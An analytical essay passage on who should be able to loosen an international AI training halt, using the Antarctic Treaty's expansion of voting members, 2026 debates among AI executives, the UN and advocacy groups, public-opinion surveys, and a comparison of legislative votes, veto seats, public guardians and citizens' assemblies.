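Heritage Foundation's *Antarctica Should Remain Off Limits to United Nations Meddling* recounts that Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, asked the UN General Assembly for a "new international agreement" on Antarctica in September 1982. At the time, the Consultative Parties were negotiating rules for mining there. The Christian Science Monitor's *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'* (1983) reported complaints that these parties met in secret and divided the membership into two classes. In a 1984 debate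 recorded by the United Nations, Antigua and Barbuda objected that "an exclusive club" was managing a continent whose ecology affects the climate everywhere.

The group's defenders thought outside control would make things worse. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, warned that a UN regime could damage the Antarctic environment and wreck one of the most successful agreements since the Second World War.

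The group responded mainly by admitting its strongest critics and potential critics. India had asked the General Assembly to discuss Antarctica in 1956 and 1958 without success, according to UN records of a 1983 debate. India and Brazil became Consultative Parties in 1983. An American diplomat told the Monitor that Mexico, China and Nigeria might follow, which would help co-opt opposition in the developing world. China received a vote in 1985. The group also began inviting members without a vote to its meetings.

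The mining plan collapsed in 1989 after Australia and France turned against it, and the parties agreed to the present ban in 1991. In another debate recorded by the United Nations, a delegate welcomed the change but argued that protecting Antarctica should be a global responsibility. Outside pressure may have helped, but the two governments that stopped the plan already had votes. The case is therefore better evidence for giving several parties a veto than for the effectiveness of outside protest.

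Malaysia also joined the Antarctic Treaty, in 2011, as its 49th member and without a vote. There were 28 Consultative Parties at the time, according to The Antarctic Sun. Malaysia had earlier challenged the treaty system before it began working with the parties, a shift that Tepper and Haward (2005), in *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica*, attribute to a mix of domestic politics and foreign interests. The parties invited Malaysia to take part after its scientists had begun research in Antarctica, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Malaysia attends Treaty meeting*.

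An agreement to halt AI could copy the practice of gradually giving more countries a vote, but it should not copy the entrance requirement. A research station does little harm, whereas a country that had to prove its importance in AI would build large data centres and hire researchers to train bigger models. The agreement could instead offer votes to countries that supply inspectors or run laboratories for testing AI safety.

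### The 2026 argument over who sets the pace

Companies outside the leading group made a similar complaint about a club after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied the next day in an essay the company published. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few dominant American companies writing them and deciding how fast the technology should advance, an arrangement he called a cartel.

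Gomez compared it to the market for credit ratings. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three firms whose ratings it would accept, but it never published criteria for other firms to qualify. Twenty-five years later, it still recognised only three. The three later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is a good warning against letting existing companies approve new ones. It applies less well to a cap on the largest training runs, which would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI before it restricted Cohere.

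Gomez also has a commercial interest. Cohere sells AI systems that banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries can run themselves, so it benefits when customers worry about depending on American rivals. He has presented the alternatives as "sovereign AI or digital serfdom" (Gomez, 2026, *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*) and has also called renting AI from foreign providers a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*). He may still be right about who should write the rules, but governments should discount his account of the danger as they would Amodei's.

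Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University and has no obvious stake in an AI company, thinks Amodei is sincere but objects that Anthropic could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. He is especially doubtful about the outside evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. Bank supervisors can do this job because the law requires banks to admit them. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission, and might earn far more by joining its staff, would find it harder to challenge the company. A law would help with this unilateral revision problem, but a government that had joined the race could still weaken it.

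Executives who oppose a slowdown also have a stake in the agreement. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips the race depends on.

On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems, and that the threat has forced the nonprofits to divert money from other work.

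If the nonprofits won, the court would impose a halt that only a judge could lift. The five American companies subject to it could not revise it, alone or together, and it would not bind their Chinese competitors. The nonprofits could also settle, and then four organisations that the public did not elect would negotiate the pace of AI with the five companies. These organisations do not sell AI, but they depend on donors who support their campaigns. The subscribers in the antitrust suit are also members of the public, and they complain that the same industry may move too slowly.

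António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants governments to make the rules. He asked UN members at the end of the Barbados summit on 23 November to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). In July, he had complained of an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The UN meeting in Geneva that month included 111 countries that had never taken part in talks on AI.

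Guterres's proposal includes shared safety measures, testing and support for poorer countries, but not a limit on training. He said the aim was not to stop innovation. The UN would gain influence from such a framework, so it has its own interest in the proposal, though not a commercial one. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to persuade the two leading AI powers to accept rules they did not write.

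### What surveys show

Neither of the Council's founding members is widely trusted to regulate AI. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to do so effectively. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own government, 53 percent the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China.

A survey of Americans that spring by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found that about four in five wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Neither survey included people in China or a question about who should be able to change an international halt. The results support giving outsiders some role but provide little evidence about what that role should be.

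### Four ways to include them

The parties could give outsiders a say in several ways, which differ in how well they would stop two rivals from agreeing to a change at others' expense.

| Method | Who chooses the representatives? | Could it stop a collusive revision? | Added risk of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative vote on any loosening | Voters, where elections are free | Yes, if the harm falls on those voters | High |
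| Council seats with a veto | Other governments | Yes, unless the parties buy their consent | High, and rises with each seat |
| Public guardian | An international court or similar body | Yes, if a tribunal agrees with the guardian | Low, if the tribunal has a deadline |
| Citizens' assembly | A lottery | Only by changing public opinion | Low, if its advice is not binding |

A legislative vote would be the most familiar method. Raising the training limit in the MIRI draft is not an amendment, so Congress would have to pass a law requiring a vote. That law could require Congress to approve any loosening, in which case supporters would need a majority. It could instead follow the rule for most American agreements on civil nuclear cooperation, which take effect after a waiting period unless Congress passes a resolution against them. The president can veto that resolution, and opponents then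 need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

A legislature might also overlook harm to foreigners. In the earlier example of two parties reopening the race, each gained 2 and expected to lose 1, while the rest of the world expected to lose 8. If AI companies kept 1.5 of a country's gain, everyone else in that country would get 0.5 and bear nearly all of the country's expected loss of 1, so their representatives should refuse. If most voters shared in the gain, the legislature would probably approve, regardless of the harm abroad.

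If other states had a veto, the two parties would have to take some of that foreign harm into account. In the same example, a state that would suffer a tenth of the world's losses expects to lose 1 from the reopening. The two parties would together gain a net 2, so they could pay that state slightly more than 1 for its vote and still gain. If two such states had to consent, the payments would use up the whole gain and the deal would fail, so the second veto adds more protection than the first.

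The size of the state also matters. A state that would suffer a thousandth of the losses expects to lose 0.01 and might sell its vote for little more than that. Giving each veto to a large region would be safer, because the region's governments would have to agree among themselves before accepting any payment. But each additional veto gives its holder a chance to demand payment for allowing a good change.

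A public guardian could oppose a harmful change without having a veto. Charities provide a model. The public benefits from a charity, but often no particular person has the right to sue when its trustees misuse the money. In England and the American states, the attorney general can act on the public's behalf. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after the company accepted conditions, including that its nonprofit parent would stay in control.

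The guardian of a halt agreement would receive the evidence for any proposal to loosen the agreement and could ask a tribunal to block it. A second guardian could represent future people, just as courts sometimes appoint someone to represent unborn beneficiaries when a family wants to change a trust. If the tribunal had to rule within, say, 90 days, a guardian could not delay a good change indefinitely.

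The guardian's independence would depend on who appointed it. A guardian chosen by the US and Chinese governments would probably avoid offending them, so an international court or the UN General Assembly should choose. The office would also need protection from abolition. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, with the power to comment on bills and request time to study them, but did not appoint a successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006.

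A citizens' assembly would bring in ordinary people by lottery. Ireland asked 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair to study its constitutional ban on abortion. They recommended replacing it, and voters did so in a 2018 referendum. In a worldwide assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. Such a group would reflect who would be harmed far better than the Council would. But it could not make either power listen, and its Chinese members might not feel free to criticise their government.

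### The case against letting more people in

A serious objection to giving outsiders a vote on every change is that consultation takes time, and a dangerous discovery may require an immediate response. The objection is weaker if outsiders vote only on loosening the limit, because the parties could still tighten it at once. Occasionally a loosening might be urgent too, for instance to train a model that could stop a cyberattack. A small exemption for defensive work, with a short expiry date, would be safer than giving the parties a general right to skip the outside vote.

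Secrecy is a harder problem. Others might learn how to use a new training method from evidence about it, and inspection reports could reveal weaknesses in a data centre's security. The MIRI draft keeps detailed test results secret unless the head of the technical body decides that releasing them may reduce the chance of extinction. A hundred people chosen by lottery could not reliably keep such secrets. A guardian with a security clearance could read the evidence and publish only a conclusion, but the public would then have to trust the guardian's judgement.

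Wider participation might also bring in people who want to race. In the Gallup survey, about four in five Americans thought it was important for their country to have more advanced AI than other countries. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 percent of people in China and 80 percent in Indonesia thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Participants in the Barbados summit wanted shared regional pools of AI chips so that poorer countries would have more computing power. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which sells access to AI over the internet, said there that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South.

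Some of these wishes are compatible with a halt, since a country could use more chips to run existing models. If outsiders can only refuse a loosening, even a public that favours racing cannot loosen the limit by itself. At worst, it would approve a loosening that the parties had already agreed. That approval could still do harm by making a reckless decision look legitimate. Giving the same public a veto over tightening would be more dangerous, because it could then keep a limit that the parties had recognised as too high.
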